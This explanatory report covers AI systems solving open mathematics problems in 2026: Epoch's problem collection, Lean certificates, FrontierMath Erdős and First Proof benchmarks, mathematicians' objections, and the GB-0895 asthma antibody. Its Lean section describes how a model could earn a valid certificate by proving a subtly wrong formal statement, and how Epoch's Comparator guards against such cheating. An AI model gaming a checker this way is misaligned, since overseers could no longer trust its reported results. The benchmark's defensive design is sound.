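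Mathematicians already had an explicit presentation for every prime p greater than 2. For p = 2, they had one for some larger number systems built from the 2-adic numbers, but not for the 2-adic numbers themselves. According to Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q_2*, finding one would fill a gap in the theory and help mathematicians count the extensions of these number systems that have a given Galois group.

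The question had been open for more than 40 years but wasn't one of the field's major problems. David Roe, who proposed it for the collection, expected the main difficulty to be a messy answer. Solving it seems to have taken patience and attention more than a revolutionary idea, which fits its place in the "solid result" tier.

Roe himself got the first answer that passed the verifier, from Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 24 June, David Turturean sent Epoch another, which GPT-5.5 Pro had produced in software he designed. Neither answer came with a proof. A submission gives certain exponents only as remainders after division by 85,667,662,080, and such finite tests can't prove a claim about an infinite group. In early July, Epoch said both answers were likely correct.

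Claude Fable 5 was unavailable by then, so Roe and Turturean tried to get a full proof from OpenAI's models. They finished it in late July, mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro. Fable had been the first to find a presentation that passed, so accounts of the problem credit different models.

Epoch labels the problem "AI". That's reasonable for the presentation, which the problem asked for and which two systems from different companies produced. The proof involved more collaboration. Two mathematicians turned a promising answer into an established theorem, so "autonomous" here doesn't mean that no mathematician was needed.

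### Records for curves and polynomials

Four of the remaining problems required an object that beats a known record. Epoch AI marks such a problem as solved once somebody breaks the original record, because people had worked hard to improve that record. Partial progress on other kinds of problem doesn't count. For example, Epoch AI's *Book Ramsey Numbers* describes a question about networks that mathematicians have settled for every size up to 21 and for an infinite family of larger sizes. The problem remains "unsolved" because a solution must give a construction that works for every size. In September, Epoch stopped posting incremental results.

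**Elliptic curves of large rank.** An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Its rational points are the solutions in which x and y are both fractions or whole numbers. One is (3, 5), since 5² = 3³ − 2. The tangent to the curve at this point meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), which is another rational point. Drawing more lines through known points in this way generates further points. The rank of the curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the rational points, leaving aside a finite set that repeats in cycles. The curve y² = x³ − 2 has rank 1.

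Curves of high rank are very hard to find, and mathematicians don't know whether the rank can grow without limit. In August 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun raised the record to 29, the first improvement in 18 years. Quanta Magazine (2024) covered their curve as evidence on whether the rank has a limit, one of the oldest questions about such equations. Epoch asked for a curve of rank at least 30 and hoped that an AI system would need a useful new idea to find one.

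A curve of rank at least 30 appeared on a public leaderboard on 20 August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*. The entry credited Claude, with Alpöge and Ava Howell. Three days later the same team posted one of rank at least 31. A program checks such a claim by confirming that the listed points lie on the curve and that none of them can be generated from the others, which proves a minimum rank. The ranks are exactly 30 and 31 if certain standard conjectures hold.

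Breaking the record twice in three days after such slow progress is impressive, and it again suggests that the method can produce more than one result. Epoch doesn't describe the method, so it's hard to tell whether the team found the new idea Epoch had hoped for. Epoch placed the problem in the lowest of its four tiers, and a curve of rank 31 doesn't settle whether ranks are bounded.

**Torsion points on genus-2 curves.** Epoch's next problem concerns curves of the form y² = f(x), where f has degree 6. The rational points on such a curve can't be added directly as they can on an elliptic curve, but suitable pairs of points can. A torsion point is an element of the resulting system that gives zero when added to itself a certain number of times, called its order. Barry Mazur proved that the largest possible prime order on elliptic curves is 7, but nobody knows the limit for genus-2 curves.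 The record was 29, set by Franck Leprévost, and Epoch asked for a prime order of at least 31.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved this problem during a test on 30 July, the day before Epoch released the expanded collection. It searched the web and found a suitable curve in a public repository maintained by Edgar Costa and Timo Keller. Epoch AI's *A Genus 2 Curve over the Rationals with a Rational Torsion Point* explains that anyone who examined the curve's torsion would have recognised it as a solution, but apparently nobody had. Epoch counted the problem as solved on release and set a new target of 37.

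This is the weakest of the nine as evidence that AI can do new mathematics. The model did useful research work in choosing which existing curves to test and identifying the right one. But Costa and Keller had already produced the curve, and the problem had "resisted" mathematicians only in that they hadn't looked there. A count of new mathematical objects found by AI could reasonably exclude it, leaving eight.

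**Genus-2 curves with many rational points.** Gerd Faltings proved that a genus-2 curve has only finitely many rational points, but how many it can have is an open question. Elkies and Michael Stoll found one with 642 in 2008. Solving Epoch AI's *Many Rational Points on a Genus-2 Curve* requires finding a curve with more. A program checks an answer by substituting each point into the curve's equation with exact arithmetic and counting the points that satisfy it.

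The record bears on a conjecture by Lucia Caporaso, Joe Harris and Mazur, which implies that a single upper limit on the number of rational points applies to all genus-2 curves with rational coefficients. A curve with 643 or more points would raise the lowest possible value of that limit but would not show whether the limit exists. Epoch listed the problem as unsolved on 25 August. If it is one of the nine, somebody solved it in the six weeks before Benaich's report, but the solver and the new record are unconfirmed.

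**Littlewood polynomials.** Every coefficient of a Littlewood polynomial is +1 or −1. Its Mahler measure is the geometric mean of its absolute value over the unit circle, which is the set of complex numbers at distance 1 from zero. Dividing the measure by the square root of the number of coefficients gives a normalised value of at most 1. A value near 1 means the polynomial's absolute value is almost the same all the way round the circle.

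When the leading coefficient is 1, the Mahler measure also equals the product of the sizes of the roots outside the circle. For x + 1, the only root lies on the circle, so the measure is 1 and the normalised value is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For x² + x − 1, the only root outside the circle is about −1.618, so the normalised value is 1.618/√3, or about 0.93.

Kurt Mahler asked how large this value can be for polynomials of large degree. *Mahler's problem and Turyn polynomials* (Mossinghoff, 2024) set a record of just over 0.95 with a family of polynomials whose coefficients come from shifting a known pattern of signs. The problem is hard in a similar way to the Hadamard problem, because the number of sign patterns doubles with each extra coefficient and a promising short pattern may not extend to longer ones. As with the curves with many points, the details of the solution are unconfirmed.

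### The irrationality of ζ(5)

The two remaining problems are among the most important in the group, and the solution to each was a proof of a kind that Epoch's verifier couldn't have checked. The first was whether the infinite sum ζ(5) = 1 + 1/2⁵ + 1/3⁵ + 1/4⁵ + … is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. The corresponding sum with squares, ζ(2), equals π²/6 and is irrational. Roger Apéry surprised mathematicians in the late 1970s by proving that ζ(3) is irrational too. *Several irrationality problems* (2025), a set of conference slides, still listed ζ(5) as open.

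Apéry's argument starts from the fact that if a number X equals p/q, then for any whole numbers a and b, the difference aX − b is a fraction with denominator q. The difference is therefore either zero or at least 1/q in size. So if we can find a and b that make it as small as we like but never zero, X can't be a fraction.

He got his numbers from a recurrence, a rule that computes each term of a sequence from the two before it:

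n³uₙ = (34n³ − 51n² + 27n − 5)uₙ₋₁ − (n − 1)³uₙ₋₂

If the first two terms are 1 and 5, the next is (117 × 5 − 1)/8 = 73. If they are 0 and 6, the next is (117 × 6 − 0)/8 = 87.75. Dividing the terms of the second sequence by those of the first gives 6/5 = 1.2 and then 87.75/73 ≈ 1.202055. ζ(3) is about 1.202057, so the second ratio matches its first five decimal places.

Speed alone isn't enough, because the second sequence contains fractions such as 87.75. Clearing the denominators multiplies the difference by a factor that grows about 20-fold with each step. But the difference itself shrinks about 34-fold per step, so the product still goes to zero. For ζ(5), nobody had found a recurrence in which the difference shrinks faster than this factor grows.

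Epoch AI's *Apéry-Style Irrationality Proofs via Linear Recurrences* asked for a linear recurrence that could be used to prove any one of five constants irrational, including ζ(5). The verifier would have tested the first 650 terms numerically. The solution uses a different method to prove that ζ(5) is irrational, so it doesn't have the requested form. Epoch still marked the problem solved, which seems right because mathematicians care far more about the irrationality than about the recurrence.

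The proof comes with a Lean certificate, and the problem is the only one of the nine confirmed to be in the "breakthrough" tier. This suggests that Benaich's count includes at least one problem that was famous and very hard.

It is less clear how the work was divided between people and AI. Epoch labelled the solution "human + AI" because it believed the criteria were met, and promised to update the label if it learned more. On 6 October, a proof by an internal OpenAI model settled a second of the five targets, Catalan's constant, which is the sum 1 − 1/3² + 1/5² − 1/7² and so on. Epoch lists all five constants as one problem, so this result didn't add to the count of nine.

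### The core of committee elections

The last problem comes from the theory of voting. Voters elect a committee of k people, and each voter approves as many candidates as they like. If the seats went to the candidates with the most approvals, a majority could win every seat. Economists and computer scientists want committees that also represent smaller groups in proportion to their size.

The core is one way to make this precise. A committee is in the core if no group of voters can object to it. A group can object if it can propose a smaller set of candidates that fills no more than the group's proportional share of the k seats, and every member of the group approves more candidates in that set than in the whole committee.

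*The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025) studies this question. Peters's poster on the same work includes an example with four voters and eight seats. Two of the voters make up half the electorate, so they may propose four candidates. They find four such that each of them approves three. If each approves only two members of the elected committee, their objection is valid and the committee isn't in the core.

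Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced the core for these elections in 2016 and asked whether it always contains at least one committee. They noted that every known voting rule sometimes elects a committee outside it. The question is hard because meeting one group's objection means replacing members whom other voters support, which can give another group grounds to object. There is no obvious guarantee that repeating this process ever leads to a committee that no group has grounds to object to.

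Peters had proved in 2025 that a core committee always exists when there are up to eight seats. In May 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters proved it for elections of any size in which the voters cast at most five different ballots (*Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Five Voter Types*). Both papers left the general question open.

The same three researchers then used GPT-6 Astra to prove that the core is never empty. Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* had asked for an election with an empty core, so its verifier could never have accepted any answer. Epoch's rules cover this case, and it marked the problem as solved.

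The authors attribute the main idea and the proof to Astra and a "lengthy interactive session". Peters told Epoch that he doubted the team would have found the proof without the model, but that Astra didn't appear able to solve the problem from a simple prompt. His account is unusually good evidence of who did what, because he is a specialist who had spent years on the question and had just published the best partial results. It supports both parts of the "human + AI" label and suggests that the people contributed largely by guiding the model through a problem they understood well.

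Epoch rates the result a major advance. Theorists now know that the kind of fair committee they were looking for exists, but that doesn't by itself give a voting authority a practical way to find one. In a large election, finding one could still take a great deal of computation.

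## How much of AI's work in mathematics does the count of nine capture?

The nine solutions are only a small part of AI's work in mathematics. Two days before Benaich published his report, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, and some of AI's most celebrated results came earlier. By early December AI had also proved the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch's count still has an advantage over most company announcements because it comes from a published list that includes the problems AI has failed to solve.

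### Results that were public before the report

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row at unit spacing give n − 1 such pairs. A square grid gives almost 2n, since most points have one neighbour to the right and another above. Erdős knew of arrangements that give slightly more pairs, but he conjectured that the number could not keep growing as fast as n^c for any fixed exponent c above 1.

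An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. According to the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, it used results from algebraic number theory to construct sets of points with n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is about 10⁻³⁸. The conjecture excluded every exponent above 1, so even this tiny excess refutes it, though it makes no difference for any set of points that somebody could draw. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

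Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, had been sceptical of earlier AI solutions because many settled obscure questions with small changes to known techniques, but he makes an exception for this one. Adamczewski and Bloom call it, together with two later solutions, "a watershed moment" for AI in mathematical research. In July, Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture was that if a map given by polynomials changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, then other polynomials can reverse it.

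On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten problems with no progress on their main question for at least a decade. One of them concerns a set of points in which every pair is linked and each link has one of k colours. With two colours, five points can avoid a triangle of a single colour, but six can't. OpenAI's model proved that the largest number of points that can avoid such a triangle grows faster than exponentially as k increases.

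OpenAI said the tokens (the units of text a model processes) needed to find the solutions cost about $2,000. The wording suggests that this was the total for all ten, or about $200 each. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to mean up to $2,000 per problem, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

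In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63% of these problems, or about 234, and special cases of another 27%.

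The October release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists had used for years as an unproved assumption. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless every problem in a huge class called NP can be solved efficiently. One example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements such as networks.

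The October release probably came too late for Benaich to include, but he could have included the results from May to September. Any of them would have been stronger evidence than most of the nine that AI solves problems that professionals had failed to solve. Benaich instead relied on Epoch AI's count, which understated his case. Epoch AI treats the unit-distance result as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions, and uses its collection to find out how often AI can do so.

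### From a prompt to a certificate

For its September work on Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used a swarm of 10,000 agents that cost millions of dollars in computing power, while almost all of its October results came from one agent given one prompt. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays both figures from Scientific American.

The average October result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at between $100 and $1,000. At least one of the most important results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost far more.

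The model first wrote each argument in ordinary mathematical prose. In August, people used the same model to turn the arguments into papers, and the model then translated each one into Lean. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, a mathematician can know that the formal statement it proves is true without trusting the model or the company, or even understanding the argument.

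But the formal statement may not match the original question. For example, Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, this might read:

```
theorem goldbach : ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q
```

The first line means "for every whole number n, if n is greater than 2 and even", and the second means "there are primes p and q that add up to n". If somebody left out the condition `2 < n`, the statement would be false, because 2 is even but the smallest sum of two primes is 2 + 2 = 4. An AI system could disprove that statement in a few lines and obtain a valid certificate, but the result would not be evidence for or against Goldbach's conjecture.

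Differences in meaning can also be subtler than a missing condition. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another group's AI agent that attempted an Erdős problem about density, which is the share of the whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets this share never settles on one value as we count higher, so mathematicians also use an "upper" and a "lower" density. The agent disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open. The same English sentence can therefore be false, true or unsolved, depending on which density its formal version uses.

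By 10 October, 42% of OpenAI's October results had a complete Lean certificate, according to Leech and colleagues. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Confirming this should be quick for some of the most famous problems. The statement of the partial Riemann result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for a mistake. Somebody outside OpenAI has repeated the check. A problem with many specialised definitions could take an expert much longer.

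The other 58% depended on human readers or other models. OpenAI warned in the repository that some of these results "could have issues", as Fortnow notes. Within four days, it withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Retraction Watch (October 2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean catches. Seventeen corrections among 722 manuscripts is low, and repairs are normal in research mathematics, but four days was far too short for anyone to have read most of the papers.

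An error in one paper can also spread to others. The release settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem with a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so a mathematician who wants to rely on it has to check all three results.

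Certificates can be extremely long. The written disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages, but a later formal version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the extra length came from one deep theorem that the paper could cite but the formal version had to prove in full, because Lean's library didn't contain it.

### Tests with a fixed list of problems

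A company can choose which results to announce. In a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often left out the cost and the amount of human guidance. Two projects try to avoid these problems by fixing the questions and conditions in advance.

One benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, is a set of 68 conjectures that Bloom chose from the 652 open problems on his website. He picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a solution to any of them be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it must write a complete Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation.

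Epoch guards against cheating with a program called Comparator, which checks that the model has proved exactly the statement it was given, without extra assumptions, and then rechecks the whole proof with Lean's kernel. Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch had formalised itself.

Epoch published the first scores on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and versions 5 and 5.1 of Anthropic's Claude Fable) solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247.

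Epoch also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different software, outside the official test:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Including these, Epoch spent more than $220,000 on computing to solve five problems, or about $44,000 each. Counting only the successful attempts, the cost was a few hundred dollars per solution. OpenAI's August figure of $2,000 calls for the same caution, because it covers the tokens "needed to find solutions" and probably leaves out the problems that its model failed to solve.

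According to Epoch AI, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the collection's 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. One famous problem in the collection is to find the smallest number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians knew that the answer was five, six or seven, and Epoch lists each possibility as a separate conjecture. One of the October papers proves that five colours are not enough.

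The 3% from September was not an upper limit on what AI could do. In October, OpenAI used a stronger model and didn't have to meet Epoch's conditions. But the 17 solutions are not a new score for any model, because Epoch counts solutions from anyone and by any method.

The other project, First Proof, tests AI on questions that mathematicians have answered but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) describes the second round, in which the ten problems came up naturally in the contributors' own research. The advantage is that every problem has a solution that nobody can find online, but these questions are usually easier than famous open problems.

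For the third round, the organisers chose ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. They ran five AI systems between 2 and 5 October, giving each system 24 hours and no human input. Thirty experts then met to grade the anonymised answers for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. They gave wrong answers negative scores, so a system scored higher by leaving a problem blank than by answering it wrongly.

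The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, according to First Proof (2026). It is a harness built around GPT-6 Astra, meaning software that calls the model many times and checks its work. Astra on its own solved seven for $36. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round, at a higher cost. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, but the only system based on a model that anybody can download, Kimi K3, made major errors in every answer it submitted.

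The reviewers were less impressed with the writing. They judged that only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's cited earlier work adequately. A third of ProofCouncil's answers also got negative average scores for their exposition. Lean can't detect either fault, because it checks only whether a proof is correct. First Proof is therefore a useful complement to FrontierMath Erdős, although its organisers have to recruit dozens of experts for every round. First Proof accepts unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic.

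The success rates in these tests and in OpenAI's release differ so much partly because the problems do:

| Source | Problems | How somebody checks a solution | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | About 50 unsolved problems, mostly constructions | Verifier, then a mathematician | 9 solved by October, by all methods |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 difficult unsolved conjectures | Lean | 2 of 68 for one model (September) |
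| First Proof, third round | 10 solved but unpublished problems | Expert reviewers | 9 of 10 for one system |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 open problems | Lean for 42%, readers for the rest | 372 solved or advanced |

OpenAI made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried in October and fully solved about 6%. A writer at the newsletter Understanding AI had guessed that the rate behind the August results was at most 1% to 5%. Both October rates are far below the 90% on First Proof, but its problems all had short solutions. They are higher than Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, where Bloom had picked the hardest problems and the model had to write its proof in Lean within a small budget.

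An announcement that lists only successes makes the success rate look like 100%. Readers also need the number of attempts, and OpenAI deserves credit for giving it in October.

### From October to December

In August the rate of discovery still looked fairly ordinary on the best-known lists of problems. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared several lists, including David Hilbert's from 1900, Stephen Smale's from 1998, the seven Millennium Prize problems and 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green. Across all the lists, AI had helped solve three problems in 2026, counting half of one of Green's. METR called this "some evidence of acceleration", but weak evidence. Problems on Green's list alone had been solved at a rate of just under two a year since 2019, so three was not a dramatic change.

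METR also looked at how quickly large matrices can be multiplied. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, where the exponent ω is 3 for the schoolbook method and about 2.81 for the method Strassen discovered in 1969. By 2024 the record was 2.371339. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024, and none of them came from AI.

Two months later, one of OpenAI's October papers lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. For matrices with a thousand rows, n³ is a billion and n^(9/4) is about 5.6 million, though the formula leaves out constant factors that can make such a method useless in practice. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. He found this second proof more surprising, because he had thought that proving the exponent must be above 2 might be about as hard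 as P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

The Riemann hypothesis was proved in two steps that fall. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, a formula that encodes how the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians knew that the important zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and Bernhard Riemann guessed in 1859 that they all lie on the line through the middle, at ½. OpenAI's October paper proved that none lies beyond 7/8, which also rules out the mirror-image region below 1/8. Before that, nobody had excluded more than a sliver at the edges of the strip.

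These positions determine how well a standard formula predicts the number of primes below x. The October result limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). When x is 10¹⁶, these limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November as 17.4 million lines of Lean. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified the proof a day later, after several independent checks. By 25 November there was a version with only 76,000 lines, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (November 2026) also confirmed.

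Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026). If Epoch's labels applied to this proof, "human + AI" would probably fit better than "AI".

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that researchers had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. The conjecture compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large grids, only the determinant has a known shortcut, even though the permanent looks simpler because it has no minus signs. The companies proved that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. Aaronson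 (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's version gives the stronger bound. He also reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that AI settled one of his own conjectures earlier that month.

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem. Any square matrix of complex numbers has at least one direction that it leaves unchanged, apart from stretching or turning within it. The problem is whether, similarly, every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than zero and the whole space. The answer is no. An internal Claude model found a counterexample and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026). A formal version also passed computer proof checkers.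 Epoch's kind of verifier couldn't have tested this counterexample, because the operator acts on an infinite-dimensional space and somebody has to prove that no suitable subspace exists.

The best measure of the whole period comes from djbinder, who ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined and eight times the previous record for a full year. Among the top 300, a fifth of AI's results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share of counterexamples was similarly low in OpenAI's October release.

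Papers may mention a problem often because it is easy to state, so djbinder's ranking measures fame more than depth. But it is much harder to dismiss than a company's own selection, because the companies did not choose which problems the literature mentioned. The count also shows that Benaich's figure of nine solutions, most of them to problems that few people outside the field had heard of, went from a cautious description of AI in mathematics on 8 October to a very incomplete one by December.

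### What mathematicians object to

Many of the objections to these results concern how they were obtained rather than whether the proofs are correct. After the unit-distance result in May, critics complained that OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it obtained the result. New Savanna (2026) quotes one of them, Martin, who said that OpenAI had spent a great deal on Erdős problems and "got lucky with this one". Later evidence makes luck a poor explanation, because Astra solved two of Epoch's Erdős conjectures on every attempt and OpenAI's next model made progress on hundreds of problems.

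The complaint about secrecy has held up better. OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted in October, but it published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. A certified proof is valid however many failures came before it, but secrecy makes it harder to judge how much people at the company contributed and how likely the model is to solve the next problem.

Another objection is that a count treats unequal problems as equal. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate unlimited open problems, for example by asking for a very distant digit of π. Very few are worth solving, because most solutions would reveal nothing about any other question. He compares the good problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean, and worries that AI is using them up faster than mathematicians can replace them.

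Some people have tried to weigh the results by importance. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI's October release covered 90 of the top 500 problems in one ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). But language models made that ranking by comparing pairs of problems, and ProofAtlas warns that it doesn't represent expert consensus. Bloom's selection and djbinder's count are better evidence because they don't depend on a model's rankings. They lead to a similar conclusion, that AI solved many obscure problems, especially early on, but by late 2026 was also solving the ones that mathematicians cared about most.

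The most serious objection concerns understanding. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, because the reasons help them solve other problems. A drafter of the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles on AI and mathematics, writes in Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that in September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal declared a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field.

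Dana Moshkovitz's reaction to the October release illustrates the problem. She had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, and is as well prepared to read one as almost anyone. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper "so horribly written" that she couldn't read it without help from AI. She said it had irrelevant citations and key claims scattered through the text. But she also thought that it contained a completely new construction and that people had a lot to learn from it. The certificate had settled whether the conjecture was true, but she still wanted to know whether a more natural proof existed.

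Some mathematicians have organised against AI companies. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026) announced its founding in September. Its members publicly promise not to work for these companies or publish AI-generated texts, and they can also promise to avoid AI in their core mathematical work. In *Slow Maths*, Isabelle Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares using AI to doping in sport. She partly blames mathematicians themselves for rewarding technical prowess and long lists of publications.

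The association condemned OpenAI's October release the next day. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", AHM (2026) wrote, calling the release of over 700 files a show of power instead of scholarship. It also accused OpenAI of ignoring its own advisers, a group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study. According to the association, the advisers began their first statement by saying that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models.

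OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice about how to release the results. Both accounts could be accurate, since the group could advise on how to publish a result without approving of producing it. If the association describes the first statement correctly, OpenAI followed the part of the advice that was easier to accept.

Aaronson replied two days later that the association speaks only for its members, and he called the idea that nobody should solve open problems with AI "totally untenable". He argues mainly that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, including companies that mathematicians dislike. He also sees no reason why holding back would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers, and he doubts that anyone could enforce such a rule once ordinary subscribers have access to similar models.

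This convincingly answers the claim that OpenAI needed permission, but it is a weaker answer to the association's point about understanding, which Aaronson largely shares. He noted that people had understood hardly any of the October proofs, and he wants to keep human understanding at the centre of the field. He also thinks mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better.

There is some evidence that mathematicians' understanding can catch up with AI's results. Sawin improved on the unit-distance construction within days, and OpenAI lists five later papers that build on it, including one by Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues that disproves another well-known conjecture for the real numbers. But that was a single 18-page argument that specialists could all read at once, whereas in October they received hundreds of papers on the same evening. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and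 conferences where mathematicians can study the major results, and to improve the writing and citations in future releases.

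## What is GB-0895, and what did AI contribute to it?

GB-0895 is an experimental antibody for severe asthma that patients would take as one injection every six months. Generate:Biomedicines used AI to make it bind very tightly to TSLP, a protein that helps start asthma attacks. Doctors already prescribe tezepelumab, another antibody against TSLP, so AI didn't have to find the target. GB-0895 went straight from Phase 1 to Phase 3, and nobody knows yet whether it prevents attacks.

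### How blocking TSLP prevents asthma attacks

People with asthma have inflamed airways that narrow from time to time, which makes them wheeze and struggle for breath. Doctors call asthma severe if it takes high doses of inhaled steroids and other drugs to control, or stays uncontrolled despite them. Generate Biomedicines (2026) says in the prospectus for its stock market listing that 5 to 10% of asthma cases are severe. An attack, or exacerbation, can require a course of steroid tablets or a stay in hospital.

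According to *Targeting TSLP in Asthma* (2022), the cells that line the airways release thymic stromal lymphopoietin (TSLP) in response to allergens, viruses, bacteria, pollutants and smoke. TSLP attaches to receptors on immune cells, which then set off several kinds of inflammation. The signals that follow include IL-5, which helps the body produce white blood cells called eosinophils, and IL-13, which increases mucus and makes the airways more sensitive. Eosinophils in the blood and nitric oxide in the breath tend to rise with this inflammation, so doctors use both as biomarkers, or measurements that track a disease.

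An antibody is a Y-shaped protein whose two tips bind to a specific target. While an antibody is bound to TSLP, TSLP can't activate its receptor. The patient still breathes in pollen or catches colds, but the airways react less, so an attack is less likely.

In 2021, US regulators approved tezepelumab, an antibody from Amgen and AstraZeneca. Most other antibodies for severe asthma block a single later step and suit only certain types of the disease, while tezepelumab has worked across the known types, according to *Tezepelumab in patients with allergic and eosinophilic asthma*. According to Generate, an estimated 40% of people with severe asthma have eosinophil counts below 150 per microlitre of blood, and tezepelumab is the only effective approved antibody for them.

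Generate chose to start with targets like this one, whose biology other companies had already tested in patients. This makes GB-0895 more likely to work, but it also limits what a successful trial would show. Success would be evidence that AI can help improve an antibody, but not that AI can discover how to treat a disease.

### Fewer injections

Patients receive tezepelumab every four weeks, while Generate aims to give GB-0895 every 26 weeks. The company cites an analysis of insurance claims from more than 10,000 Americans on asthma antibodies, which found that only about 20% took their drug at least 80% of the time and roughly half stopped within a year. Fewer injections would probably help some patients, but others may have stopped because of cost, side effects or disappointing results, which a longer gap between doses wouldn't fix.

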